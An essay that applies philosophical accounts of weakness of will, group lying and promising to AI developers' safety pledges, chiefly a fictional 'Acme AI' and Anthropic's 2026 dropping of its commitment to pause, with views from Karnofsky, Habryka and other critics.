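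A failure of commitment occurs when a group has an aim but is too divided to commit to any way of pursuing it. For example, Republicans and Democrats may each reason sensibly as parties while the United States as a whole is unable to act on climate change. At Acme, half the leadership might think making AI safe requires slow testing, and the other half that it requires staying ahead of careless rivals. If they can't agree, launches continue by default.

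In a failure of rationality, the group is committed to its aim but misjudges its options. One cause is adaptive preference, the tendency to think less of whatever seems out of reach. Hernandez Flowerman describes how American policy proposals shifted from a warming limit of 1.5°C towards limits of 2°C or 3°C, because stronger measures had little chance of passing. Acme's managers might likewise take the launch date as fixed and gradually come to think that two weeks of good testing is about as useful as six.

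True akrasia, as she calls it, occurs later, when the group has judged what would be best but doesn't decide to do it. She explains this by noting that a minority can often block the decision. The US Senate, for example, gives every state an equal vote whatever its population, and its filibuster lets a minority hold up legislation that most members support. At Acme, the board may judge that a model should wait, but changing the launch calendar requires the consent of the head of sales, who refuses.

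A group can also fail to follow through on a decision because it revises its decisions too readily. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under one president, left it under the next and rejoined under a third. Hernandez Flowerman rejects the excuse that each administration is a new agent. If a new chief executive at Acme cut the testing period to two weeks after a bad quarter, they couldn't use that excuse either.

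Groups also revise their decisions for good reasons. On her view, a revision is unreasonable if it prevents the group from doing what would best fit its own judgements about how to achieve its basic aims. This criterion is easier to apply to a government that neglects a danger to its citizens than to a company with two purposes. If Acme exists both to make AI safe and to make money, its directors can nearly always claim that a shorter test serves one of these purposes.

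Her account may also be too broad. On Davidson's definition, an akratic person has already judged that one option is better, so someone who is torn between two options, or who misjudges what is possible, is not usually akratic. Of her four breaks, only true akrasia clearly fits that definition, while the failure to follow through fits Holton's idea of wrongly reconsidering a resolution. The other two look more like indecision and error. She also considers whether game theory, which explains such failures by the incentives of separate players, would explain them better than any talk of a will. She replies that its models leave out the difficulty of getting a generally supported plan carried out, because they assume perfectly rational players with simple preferences. This reply is weaker for a company that mainly wants revenue, because its preferences are simpler than a country's.

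Even so, knowing where the process fails is useful because the remedies differ. Hernandez Flowerman suggests that a group with conflicting incentives may need to change them, whereas a group that suffers from true akrasia may need to abolish some of its vetoes. For an AI developer, whether abolishing a veto helps depends on what happens if nobody acts. Acme's head of sales can defeat its testing rule by vetoing delays, but a head of safety who could veto launches would protect the rule. Hernandez Flowerman makes a similar point about governments, saying that obstacles to action may be good if they stop a powerful state from acting rashly.

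### Accident, insincerity and rogue staff

Silver suggests that wrongdoing out of weakness is generally less blameworthy than wrongdoing with full resolve. If he is right, a company that has broken its word has a motive to plead weakness, and outsiders need some way to check whether the plea is true. Silver admits that checking is difficult even with individuals, and he discusses three things that are easy to confuse with corporate weakness.

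The lapse may have been an accident. Chip can forgive himself if he forgets his resolution once and eats a chocolate without thinking, but not if he tends to forget when it is convenient. Silver would ask how often the accidents happen and how much is at stake, since we expect more precautions when the stakes are high. It is bad luck if a power failure cuts short the tests on one of Acme's models, but if tests required by a rule about dangerous abilities are cut short four times in a year, that suggests Acme should have done something about the cause.

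The company may also have been insincere. Silver would look at whether it has a history of doing what it says, and whether the lapse fits the strategy we can infer from its behaviour. Bad conduct that is easy or expedient looks more like weakness if it departs from that strategy. If Acme has always tried to launch before its rivals, its short tests look more like insincerity, because they fit its strategy.

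Or the company may not have acted at all, because employees went against its instructions. Silver says that deciding when this is the case is one of the hardest questions for anyone who believes in corporate responsibility, and that he has no general answer. He compares it to deciding whether a person who bites their nails is weak-willed or compulsive. The usual test is how far the person could have resisted. But a nail-biter could always resist by having themselves tied down, and we don't normally blame people for failing to go that far. So we have to ask how much control the company had over its staff and how much it should have had.

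If an engineer at Acme secretly published a model against explicit orders, evading good security, most people would blame the engineer. If managers cut tests short for a year while the directors received the launch dates and asked no questions, the conduct was well within Acme's control. The case of the head of releases who broke the rule to help hospitals falls in between, and it probably matters whether Acme did anything when it found out. Silver thinks companies have a reason to accept a fair standard of control, because they want praise for what their employees do well. A company can't take that credit and also blame rogue employees for everything its employees do badly.

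### The harm in tighter control

Silver thinks that supervising employees more closely often fails to address why they aren't following a company's resolution. Some companies announce a resolution without a plan for carrying it out, and employees continue as before because nobody has told them what to do differently. Others reward conduct that conflicts with the resolution. Acme has both problems, and monitoring its engineers would solve neither. It would do better to put six weeks of testing into the launch calendar and stop paying managers to launch by dates that don't allow for it. Silver also recommends that companies explain their values well enough for employees to judge for themselves which conduct fits those values, even if they don't share them.

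Close supervision is expensive, and Silver worries that it can itself be wrong. Companies that police their employees may invade their privacy and dominate them. Even trying to win staff over to the company's values can become a form of domination, and people who are afraid of losing their jobs may only pretend to agree. Control can also make conduct worse. Silver cites Stansbury and Barry (2007) on ethics programmes that control employees so closely that they may become less able to deal with new moral situations. That would be a serious fault in a company that tests AI models, because a new model may be dangerous in a way that nobody thought to put on the checklist. A tester whose job has become completing the checklist is less likely to notice such a danger, or to feel entitled to delay the launch.

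## The view that the values were never held

A company can fail to keep a resolution only if it has made one. A cynic would say that Acme AI showed no weakness of will, because its board issued a statement without deciding anything about testing.

The same argument applies to a real developer that promises to pause if its models become too dangerous. The developer benefits as soon as it publishes the promise, because worried researchers become willing to work there and critics relax. It would have to pause only years later, if at all, and it can rewrite the promise before then. Its business also depends on keeping up with rivals, which a long pause would prevent. If its leaders always expected to decide about a pause when the time came, they never resolved to pause, just as Roth's undecided cyclist never intended to go cycling.

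### Cheap talk and costly signals

Suppose two developers, Prudent and Hasty, would each gain $100 million in business if customers trusted them. Prudent intends to test its models for dangerous abilities and Hasty doesn't. Both publish the same pledge never to release an untested model. If it costs nothing to publish and nobody will penalise a company for breaking it, the pledge is what game theorists call "cheap talk", and Hasty has as much reason to publish it as Prudent does. A customer who thought beforehand that half of all developers were careful should still think so afterwards.

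Suppose each company can also deposit $500 million with an outside body, which keeps the money if inspectors find that the company released an untested model. Prudent thinks it has a 5% chance of slipping up and losing the deposit, so it would lose $25 million on average. Hasty expects to skip the tests and thinks inspectors would catch it 60% of the time, so it would lose $300 million on average. Prudent therefore makes the deposit and Hasty doesn't, which lets customers tell them apart.

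The deposit is a costly signal. It works because it costs the careful company less than trust is worth and the careless company more. If trust were worth $400 million, Hasty would make the deposit too. Spending a lot of money isn't enough. If each company could win trust by spending $50 million on a safety conference, both would, and customers would learn nothing.

Cheap talk can be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing, as when two friends arrange where to meet. Developers and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, but they may want different things when a test would delay a profitable launch. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, advises governments that they can make their intentions in AI credible through pledges that carry a "political, reputational, or monetary" penalty for backing down. Breaking a published policy usually harms a developer's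 reputation to some degree, so such a policy is rarely pure cheap talk. The extent of the harm depends on whether outsiders notice the breach and respond.

### Policies for show

Sociologists have explained empty policies without supposing that anyone is dishonest. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because other people expect a proper organisation to have them. The structures bring legitimacy, and with it money and staff, whether or not they improve the work. Following them all closely would often interfere with the work, so organisations separate their formal policies from their daily practice, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. On this view, Acme's testing rule had served its purpose once people had read it. The theory would also explain why scaling policies spread so quickly among developers,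 though they might have spread as quickly if developers had thought them a good idea.

The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson regards hypocrisy as a normal way for organisations to handle demands when they can't meet them all. They satisfy some audiences with words and others with actions. *Timely Hypocrisy* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2020) quotes him as saying that "talk and decisions in one direction compensate for actions in the opposite direction". For example, a new council for gender equality reassures everyone that somebody is dealing with the problem, so action can wait. An AI developer might similarly satisfy safety researchers with a policy and investors with launches. If Brunsson is right, a safety pledge makes restraint less likely, because it relieves the pressure that might have led the developer to hold back.

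In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguish this from what they call means-ends decoupling, in which an organisation carries out its policy but the policy does little for its stated purpose. Acme could test every model for the full six weeks, and everyone involved might be sincere, but the tests could be multiple-choice chemistry questions that don't reveal whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic reported a related difficulty in 2026. Its models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but they didn't show it was high either. Outsiders therefore need to ask both whether a company follows its policy and whether the policy works.

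### Lies and bullshit

Accusing a company of insincerity is more complicated than accusing a person, because a company's members may believe different things. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has written most about this. *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint* (Hormio, 2022) gives her definition, under which a group lies if it states something it believes to be false and intends to deceive its audience about it.

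The main example in *Group belief* (Oxford University Press) is a slightly fictionalised version of the tobacco company Philip Morris. All the directors know that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they agree on an official company position that smoking is neither addictive nor harmful, and they publish this in their advertising. The company is obviously lying. But if a group believes whatever its members jointly accept as its position, then Philip Morris believes its own advertisements and isn't lying.

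This is a problem for the suggestion that a company's judgement is whatever it officially accepts. The suggestion works well enough for weakness of will, where the question is whether the company acted against its own position, but not for sincerity, because a board could make any statement sincere by voting for it first. A review of Lackey's *The Epistemology of Groups* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that the objection fails if the group can't choose its beliefs at will. For instance, its charter might fix the voting rule, and members might have to vote according to what they really think. *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief* (Schwengerer 2022) also argues that Lackey's cases are not decisive.

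On Lackey's own account, a group believes something if a significant share of its operative members (those with authority over the matter) believe it and their reasons are compatible. Suppose ten people at Acme decide on launches, and eight of them expect never to wait six weeks. Then Acme believes it will break its rule, and if it publishes the rule to make the public think otherwise, it is lying, even if the employee who wrote the announcement believed it. Lackey accepts that a group can lie when no member does, because we can authorise other people to speak for us but not to believe for us.

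If the ten approve the rule because regulators will like it, and have never thought about whether Acme will comply, Lackey would call it group bullshit. The term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a bullshitter, unlike a liar, doesn't care what the truth is. A blog post from Copenhagen Business School illustrates the idea by replacing "shared value" with "strategic CSR" in a statement about corporate responsibility and noting that the result sounds just as plausible. Bullshit may be more common than lying in corporate values statements, since it doesn't require anyone to plan to deceive.

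A company could also try to avoid lying by keeping the people who speak for it uninformed. Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, imagines a drug company's spokesperson who wrongly guesses that the directors think a pill is safe even when crushed. The directors know from confidential tests that it isn't, but they don't know what she is going to say. On many accounts of group intention, the company has not lied, because the directors intended nothing by her statement. Hyska finds this troubling if an executive kept her uninformed on purpose. An AI developer could do much the same by never showing its policy staff the launch calendar.

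Hormio's proposal covers some of these cases. She holds that an organisation's statement is honest only if the organisation reached its position in good faith and the statement either fits what its own experts know or is backed by a coherent reason for the difference. Applying this to Acme would mean comparing the published rule with what the testers and launch managers wrote to each other at the time.

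*Group Assertions and Group Lies* objects that Lackey's account can't distinguish lying from misleading, and proposes that a group asserts only what it explicitly presents as true. The distinction matters for Anthropic because its policy always stated that the company could revise it. A reader who took the commitment to pause as permanent may have been misled without the text containing a lie. There is a separate dispute about what Anthropic's employees told people in conversation.

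### Critics who called the policies empty

When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. He asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the comment in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) and agrees that those who doubted the commitments deserve credit.

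Others asked where Yudkowsky had said this in advance. One person who searched found nothing in writing that called the policy empty. The closest passage was in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, and it was about AI companies in general. Yudkowsky's institute had published work on the limits of such policies, but that work argued that testing cannot prove a model safe, which is a different complaint. Another person remembered him making several predictions of this kind to Anthropic staff at a 2024 conference, in front of at least thirty people. So there is some evidence that he predicted it, but it depends on witnesses' memories.

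Other critics did write down their doubts beforehand, including the LessWrong writer who thought Anthropic had presented its policy misleadingly. Mikhail Samin published *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy* in November 2025, three months before the change.

These critics were right to expect the commitment not to last, but that doesn't show it was insincere. A weak-willed company would also have dropped it, and so would a sincere one under enough competitive pressure. Ruben Bloom, whom Zvi also quotes, had heard from Anthropic employees in 2022 that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. He describes a pattern of abandoned assurances, but he attributes it to competition wearing commitments down.

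Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, comes closer to a charge of insincerity. He argues that Anthropic benefited enormously from the belief that its policy was binding, because that belief made working there more acceptable and held off critics. This gives the company a motive for an empty pledge, though a company that meant its pledge would have enjoyed the same benefits. Habryka also thinks Anthropic was right to abandon a policy it should never have published, and that people should hold the company accountable anyway. The example of Prudent and Hasty supports this last point. If outsiders penalise even a justified breach, companies will lose more by breaking their next pledge, and so will have less reason to make one they don't mean.

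### Aspirational talk

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen think Brunsson underestimates what talk can do. In their 2013 paper on corporate social responsibility, *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, they argue that a gap between a company's words and its conduct can help improve the conduct. A company that publishes a flattering account of itself gives employees and critics something to hold it to. A tester at Acme who asks for four more weeks has a much stronger case if the board has publicly promised six.

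Christensen and colleagues (2020) describe how Shell's idealised talk of sustainable development drew it into discussions with its critics, and how it eventually changed some of its practices. They also describe the hearing-aid company Oticon, where journalists kept asking about a new organisational structure and employees made it real partly by answering them. In interviews that Emerald Publishing summarises, one executive called public statements on social responsibility a "commitment device".

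Scaling policies have had some effects of this kind. Zvi thinks Anthropic broke its promises, but he credits its policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop similar frameworks. Laws in California and New York then adopted the idea. Even if Anthropic didn't mean its pledge in 2023, the pledge helped create legal obligations that developers can't cancel by editing their own policies.

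But talk can also replace action for a long time. Hershey, Mars and Nestlé have expressed support for ending child slavery, yet Christensen and colleagues note that West African cocoa production still relied on child labour. Failure may also alienate the employees who took the talk most seriously. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, a study of a cosmetics company with a strong reputation for sustainability, found that high aspirations raised employees' moral expectations, which can lead them to see later failures as hypocrisy. Christensen and colleagues recommend tolerating a gap between talk and action if the company documents its progress, including its failures, and outsiders keep pressing it to improve.

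This defence doesn't show that a company was sincere. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen's *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021) sets sincerity aside, because a spokesperson's state of mind is hard to establish and doesn't determine whether the words succeed. The defence also suits aspirations better than promises. Readers can allow for delay when a company "aims" to do something, but may accept a job there because it "commits" to it. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' commitments, accordingly recommends that they distinguish their plans from binding commitments.

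Sincerity can also vary within a company and change over time. Suppose Acme's directors approved the testing rule for show, but two years later the company employs forty testers who joined because of the rule and treat it as settled. By then the company may have acquired a real resolution that the directors never had, so cutting the tests short could be weakness of will.

### Tests of sincerity

Outsiders can look at the resources a company commits in advance to keeping its promise. Acme can't test for six weeks without enough testers, computing power and time in the launch calendar. A developer that seriously thinks it might have to pause would want contracts that allow late delivery and enough cash to survive without a new model. Such preparations don't prove that a policy works, as means-ends decoupling shows. But a company that makes none of them probably couldn't keep its promise even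 if it wanted to.

Another test is whether the company has made it hard to back out. A company that means to keep its promise gives up relatively little by letting someone else veto changes or by agreeing to pay for a breach. Refusal is ambiguous, because a sincere company may want to be able to correct mistakes. But such a company could still agree to announce any change several months in advance, which would keep it from dropping a rule just before a launch. Despite his criticism, Zvi thought it was better for Anthropic to abandon its commitments openly and early than to change them quietly just before a release.

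The best evidence of a company's intentions, and the hardest to get, is probably how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. Volkswagen's diesel cars controlled their emissions properly during official tests but much less well on the road, so the test results were worthless as evidence of what the company intended. One could compare the safeguards on the models an AI developer sells with those on models that only its staff use, but outsiders would usually need a whistle-blower, a court case or an inspector with access to do so.

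Silver's test of whether a lapse fits the company's demonstrated strategy could lead us to dismiss sincere commitments. Habryka calls Anthropic's old policy unworkable "given what Anthropic is trying to do", and a promise to stop does fit badly with a plan to stay at the front of the field. But people make resolutions because they expect to be tempted. Chip may mean his resolution to avoid chocolate even though it fits badly with everything he has done at previous parties. It would be more useful to check whether he changed anything when he made the resolution, such as no longer keeping chocolate in the house. At Acme, one would look for changes to the launch calendar and the bonuses in the months after the board published its rule.

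## The view that the company reasonably changed its mind

Chip may have a good reason to eat chocolate at the party even if he has thrown out all of his own. If he is diabetic and his blood sugar drops, we wouldn't call him weak-willed for taking a piece, or conclude that he never meant to abstain. Anthropic defends ending its commitment to pause in a similar way, saying that after two and a half years of working under its policy, it had learned that parts of the policy were a mistake. To assess this defence, we need a way to tell good reasons for dropping a resolution from bad ones.

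### Holton's theory of weakness of will

Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, imagines a man who is convinced that he should give up meat, has never intended to, and cheerfully admits the inconsistency. He is akratic by Davidson's definition. Holton thinks we would find him odd, and perhaps blame him, but wouldn't call him weak-willed. We would say that of someone who kept vowing to give up meat and gave in whenever he saw a rare steak.

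Holton first set out this idea in a 1999 paper, where weakness of will is "an over-ready revision of one's intentions", as he puts it in his *Bibliography*. In the later form of the theory, weakness of will is the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to the very desires that the resolution was supposed to defeat. Someone who keeps changing their mind about which restaurant to go to is fickle rather than weak-willed, because they never resolved to resist anything. In *Weakness of Will*, Feldman (2013) describes an overcommitted man called Jim who abandons some of his resolutions at random, including one to exercise three times a week. Jim isn't weak-willed about exercise, because he didn't abandon that resolution out of laziness.

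The revision must also be unreasonable to count as weakness of will. Holton describes a person who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one day. Drinking at that point would not be weak, and refusing would be stubborn.

Holton used to claim that this is what ordinary people mean by weakness of will. He and May withdrew that claim in *What in the world is weakness of will?* (2012), and acting against one's judgement may well count as weakness of will too. But Holton's theory is more useful here because it allows that Anthropic could have been weak-willed even if it sincerely believed that revising its policy was for the best.

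### When it is reasonable to reconsider

Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, Holton judges a reconsideration by whether it comes from a tendency that is reasonable to have. Feldman illustrates this with an untrained woman who strings a tightrope between two buildings and plans to walk across. She is reconsidering for a good reason if she stops at the edge to test whether the rope will hold her, but Feldman thinks she probably isn't if she stops out of sudden fear. The example shows that whether a pause is reasonable can depend on what prompts it, though fear might seem sensible in her position.

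Holton offers no complete list of reasonable tendencies. The examples that he and his commentators give amount to these rules of thumb:

- It is reasonable to reconsider if relevant information has changed.
- It is reasonable to reconsider if the resolution no longer serves its purpose, or if nobody can carry it out any more.
- It is reasonable to reconsider if persisting would cause serious suffering.
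- It is not reasonable to reconsider because of a temptation that one foresaw when making the resolution.

These rules are hard to apply because, as Socrates observed, temptation changes people's judgement as well as their desires. The philosopher Schwenkler describes being tempted to watch football instead of working on a paper. He notes that the temptation works by leading him to reconsider his plans, which is often rational. If a family emergency had come up, for example, he would have been right to change them.

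Holton answers by separating reconsidering a resolution from revising it. He describes a young, healthy smoker who wants to give up soon. No single cigarette will do her much harm, so if she weighs up this morning's cigarette on its merits, she will reasonably smoke it, and the same will be true tomorrow. She can give up only by not reopening the question. Holton thinks willpower is largely the ability to leave such questions closed. In his view, she isn't irrational to do so, because she hasn't concluded that she ought to smoke and then refused.

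On Holton's account, a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to abandon the first when tempted. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) questions whether the second intention would help, since a temptation with vivid attractions could overcome both. A developer also can't refuse ever to reconsider, as a smoker who resolves to quit can, because it would be reckless to leave its safety policy unexamined while its technology changed every few months. It has to reconsider while its rivals and investors are giving it reasons to relax the policy.

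### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case in which it seems rational to form an intention and irrational to carry it out. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. If you do, the billionaire will pay you before you are due to drink, and you can keep the money even if you don't drink.

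A million dollars is worth a day's illness, so it seems rational to form the intention. But you know tonight that when the time comes to drink tomorrow, you will already have the money, and drinking will only make you ill. It is hard to see how you can intend to do something you expect to have no reason to do.

David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to form an intention, it is also rational to carry it out. *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* rejects this, arguing in part that an intention is not a promise to yourself that you have a duty to keep. In *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, Beddor concludes that it is irrational to intend to do what you know will be irrational.

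Holton agrees that if you reconsider tomorrow, you should decide not to drink, but he is less sure that you should reconsider. The intention has already served its purpose, which is a reason to reconsider it, but you foresaw that you would want to avoid being ill, which is a reason not to. He adds that if people regularly got the necessities of life by intending to suffer pointlessly afterwards, we would raise our children never to reconsider such intentions.

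A pledge to pause may have the same structure. Suppose Acme AI's rivals will adopt testing rules only if they are convinced that Acme would pause if one of its models became dangerous. Once the rivals have adopted the rules, pausing may bring Acme only losses. If Acme's directors foresee this, they will find it hard to make the pledge sincerely.

A commenter on LessWrong compared Anthropic's decision to nuclear deterrence. A state threatens to retaliate so that nobody will attack it. Retaliating does no good once an attack has happened, but a state known to reason this way deters nobody. In the commenter's view, the whole point of the commitment to pause was for everyone to know that Anthropic would keep it, even if keeping it had become a bad idea.

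The comparison is imperfect, because drinking the toxin helps no one, whereas holding back a dangerous model might prevent a disaster. Ginet's review of Holton's 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* suggests a way to distinguish the smoker's case from the toxin case. When the smoker makes her resolution, she regards any later change of mind as a mistake she wants to guard against, while the person offered the million dollars regards the later change of mind as correct. Anthropic said in 2023 that other companies' risks would not excuse its own. This suggests that at the time it would have seen changing its mind because "our rivals are doing it anyway" as a mistake to guard against, which makes its commitment more like the smoker's.

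### Karnofsky's defence

The fullest defence of the change comes from Holden Karnofsky, who gave his own reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) on the day the company announced it. He helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy, began pushing for the revision a month later, and led the work on it.

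Karnofsky first argues that good rules are hard to choose in advance. If a company wrongly predicts what the right thing to do will be, a binding commitment makes it harder to do the right thing later. For example, Anthropic's security standard led its staff to concentrate on protecting model weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. He also thinks that people who find a rule unreasonable tend to follow its letter and ignore its purpose, and may come to resent safety work in general.

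Karnofsky then describes a "grey zone". In 2023 he imagined that a developer would reach a recognisable line, early enough to prevent serious harm but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. Instead, Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite much work, including a randomised trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A rule that requires a pause as soon as a company can't show that its model is safe would therefore take effect long before the company could convince anyone else of the danger. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused alone at that point would seem to have raised a false alarm, and that its rivals would find it easier to get funding and recruit staff.

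This is a good argument against pausing to raise the alarm, but a weaker one against pausing as a precaution, since a model that stays in the laboratory can't harm the public, whether or not anyone believes it is dangerous. Karnofsky's answer depends on his view that competing developers would mostly treat another company's pause as an opportunity.

The old policy's higher thresholds covered AI that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or automate AI research, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years. The policy seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers by then. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the business so severely that it amounted to a pause. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have been "extremely damaging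 to the company", so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that none had, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but he expects its staff to find it easier to be honest about a model's abilities and the safeguards now that less depends on what they conclude.

Suppose Chip starts lying to his sister about how much chocolate he has eaten, because she keeps his fifty dollars if he admits to eating any. Cancelling the bet would remove his reason to lie, but also his reason to abstain. It might be better to let someone else count the chocolates. Anthropic's new policy goes some way in this direction by providing for outside experts to review the company's risk reports. The policy requires these reviews only at a very high level of capability, though Karnofsky says the company is aiming for regular reviews much sooner.

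Finally, Karnofsky argues that people work harder towards goals that are ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, a task that required busy people in many departments to cooperate. The next level of safeguards had no such effect. Its goals were "daunting and abstract", so staff could either gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. He compares this to running five kilometres, where he would get a better time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record.

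The new policy has a published "roadmap" of goals. Missing one would embarrass the company and might hurt staff's performance reviews, but it wouldn't require the company to stop training models. Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked mostly through similar pressures rather than the threat of a pause, though he admits that nobody yet knows whether the roadmap will work as well.

Karnofsky was emphatic that he was not reacting to a recent political change. He had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely, and he saw the revision mainly as a correction of design flaws. Anthropic, by contrast, listed "an anti-regulatory political climate" among three causes of the change. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, whom Zvi quotes, likewise wrote that "we misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". Karnofsky explains the difference by saying that people had different ideas of what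 the first policy was for, and so have different accounts of what changed. He believes that both his account and the company's are honest.

### What Anthropic's staff had told people

Karnofsky accepts that many people thought Anthropic had bound itself to the mast, and that the company was responsible for this impression. Habryka replied that it was more than an impression, because employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company in this way. He says that when he asked them about earlier assurances that Anthropic would not advance the frontier, they answered that whatever anyone had vaguely said about that, the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it.

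Some employees also told Habryka that they were aiming to withstand state-backed hackers, and would pause if they couldn't. He has an amateur's background in computer security and thought this clearly impossible, so he predicted that the company would change the requirement before it had to meet it. By his account, nearly everyone he spoke to at Anthropic dismissed this, and some told him to defer to the company's head of security. He thinks their confidence misled outsiders too. When he argued that China would steal any powerful American model, people replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing such thefts, so preventing them must be possible.

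These conversations were private, but one exchange was in writing. A critic had complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment to pause and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy". After the revision, Habryka cited this reply as evidence of a broken promise. Hubinger answered that he had been explaining what the text said and had never claimed that it wouldn't change. Habryka compared him to the owner of a website who assures a worried user that the privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them.

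Habryka seems to have the stronger argument here, since the critic had asked what Anthropic would do and not just what its policy said. But there is also evidence that Hubinger was sincere. Zvi reports that Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause. Hubinger and Habryka had set up a prediction market on the question, and according to Habryka its terms made no exception for a change of policy. Hubinger also says that he had always tied the value of scaling policies to their becoming regulation, and that people should expect less of the policies now that this is very unlikely.

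The LessWrong commenter aysja objected to Karnofsky's description of the policy as a first version that the company was always going to improve. Readers expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the rule that it would stop if a model was too dangerous for the safeguards, because many of them thought that rule was the point of the policy. Similarly, Acme could replace a useless chemistry quiz with a better test and call that an improvement to its testing rule, but it could hardly say the same about deciding to sell untested models.

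aysja also turned Karnofsky's argument about pressure against him. If the prospect of a pause was tempting Anthropic to underestimate risks, that was a reason to doubt whether the company could govern itself, yet it had responded by committing itself to less. Karnofsky replied that the pressure was psychological, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, and didn't show that anything was wrong with the company's governance. He said that other projects he had worked on had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he had expected the same of this one. He thought there was probably some truth in the claims about broken promises, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important decisions because of it.

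### Promises to other people

Zvi argues that the revision may have been right and still have broken a promise. He doesn't think Anthropic should pause just because it once said it would. But like Habryka, he wants people to hold the company accountable, because they relied on the old commitments and breaking them made Anthropic harder to trust or coordinate with.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains why this might be so in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argues that breaking a promise is wrong because of the expectations the promiser deliberately created. Suppose I lead you to expect that I will do something, knowing that you want to be sure of it, and we both understand that I am doing this. Then I must do it unless you agree to release me or there is some special justification for not doing it. So however good Chip's reasons for dropping his resolution, he still needs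 to ask his sister to release him.

Anthropic's commitment to pause assured people about something they cared about a great deal. Some of them took jobs at the company, and others eased their criticism. The company reserved the right in the text to make changes, so anyone who read it closely had less assurance than they might have wanted, and arguably no promise in Scanlon's sense. People who heard employees compare the commitment to being tied to the mast had more assurance. Nobody could release the company from the commitment on behalf of everyone who had relied on it.

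Scanlon also describes weaker duties, which apply even to people who create expectations without promising anything. They must take care not to mislead others, and must take reasonable steps to protect those who have relied on them from loss. A timely warning may be enough protection. By this standard, Anthropic behaved fairly well in February 2026, when it explained the change at length before any pause was due. It had behaved less well until then, because it had let people go on believing something untrue. An engineer who joined in 2024 because of the commitment to pause could leave after the announcement, but would already have spent two years at the company.

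Holton comes close to Scanlon's view in lecture notes for a course on moral psychology. In *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) observes that we teach children not to reopen the question of what to do once they have promised, or once they have knowingly led someone to rely on them. He makes a similar point about exchanges of favours. If you have done your part and I then consider whether to do mine, I have already gone wrong, even if I decide to do it.

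Zvi says that for many people the scaling policies were a compromise in which developers could go ahead for now, provided they would stop if they couldn't meet their own conditions. On that view, the critics had already kept their side of it. But no one signed such a bargain, and it is hard to know how many people would have acted differently without it. Holton also allows that a person may reconsider a resolution if something far more important comes up. Karnofsky could say that reducing the risk from AI is far more important than keeping a badly designed promise.

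### Holton's test applied to Anthropic

The theory applies only if Anthropic made a resolution. Karnofsky says he never saw a voluntary pause as a core goal of scaling policies, but he wasn't at Anthropic in 2023, and the company's text from that year stated the commitment plainly. Employees who talked about a mast evidently thought the company had resolved to do something difficult. Holton also holds that nobody should form an intention they already believe they ought to reconsider and revise when the time comes. If anyone at Anthropic expected the company to drop the commitment when it became hard to keep, they should not have let the company make it.

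Anthropic had learned something new about how hard it is to measure risk. Few people in 2023 seem to have expected that a company could spend nine months studying its models without finding out whether they were dangerous, and this was a reasonable ground for reconsidering the thresholds. The difficulty of stopping state-backed hackers was less of a discovery. Habryka had pointed it out, and Karnofsky writes that he had thought such security unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon. He had supported the goal anyway, hoping that people would "figure something out". He hadn't expected everyone to treat the policy as a hard commitment that was very difficult to revise.

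Anthropic can be excused for not meeting the highest security standard, because nobody could meet it. But that doesn't excuse the company for not pausing, since the commitment to pause was meant for exactly the situation in which the safeguards weren't ready. Pausing was still possible, though very expensive. Perhaps the expense was far greater than anyone had imagined, as the thirst is for the person who gives up water. But that person gave up water out of curiosity, and could abandon the experiment without putting anyone at risk. A company that is trying to prevent catastrophes should be willing to bear much more before it decides that keeping its commitment would be stubborn.

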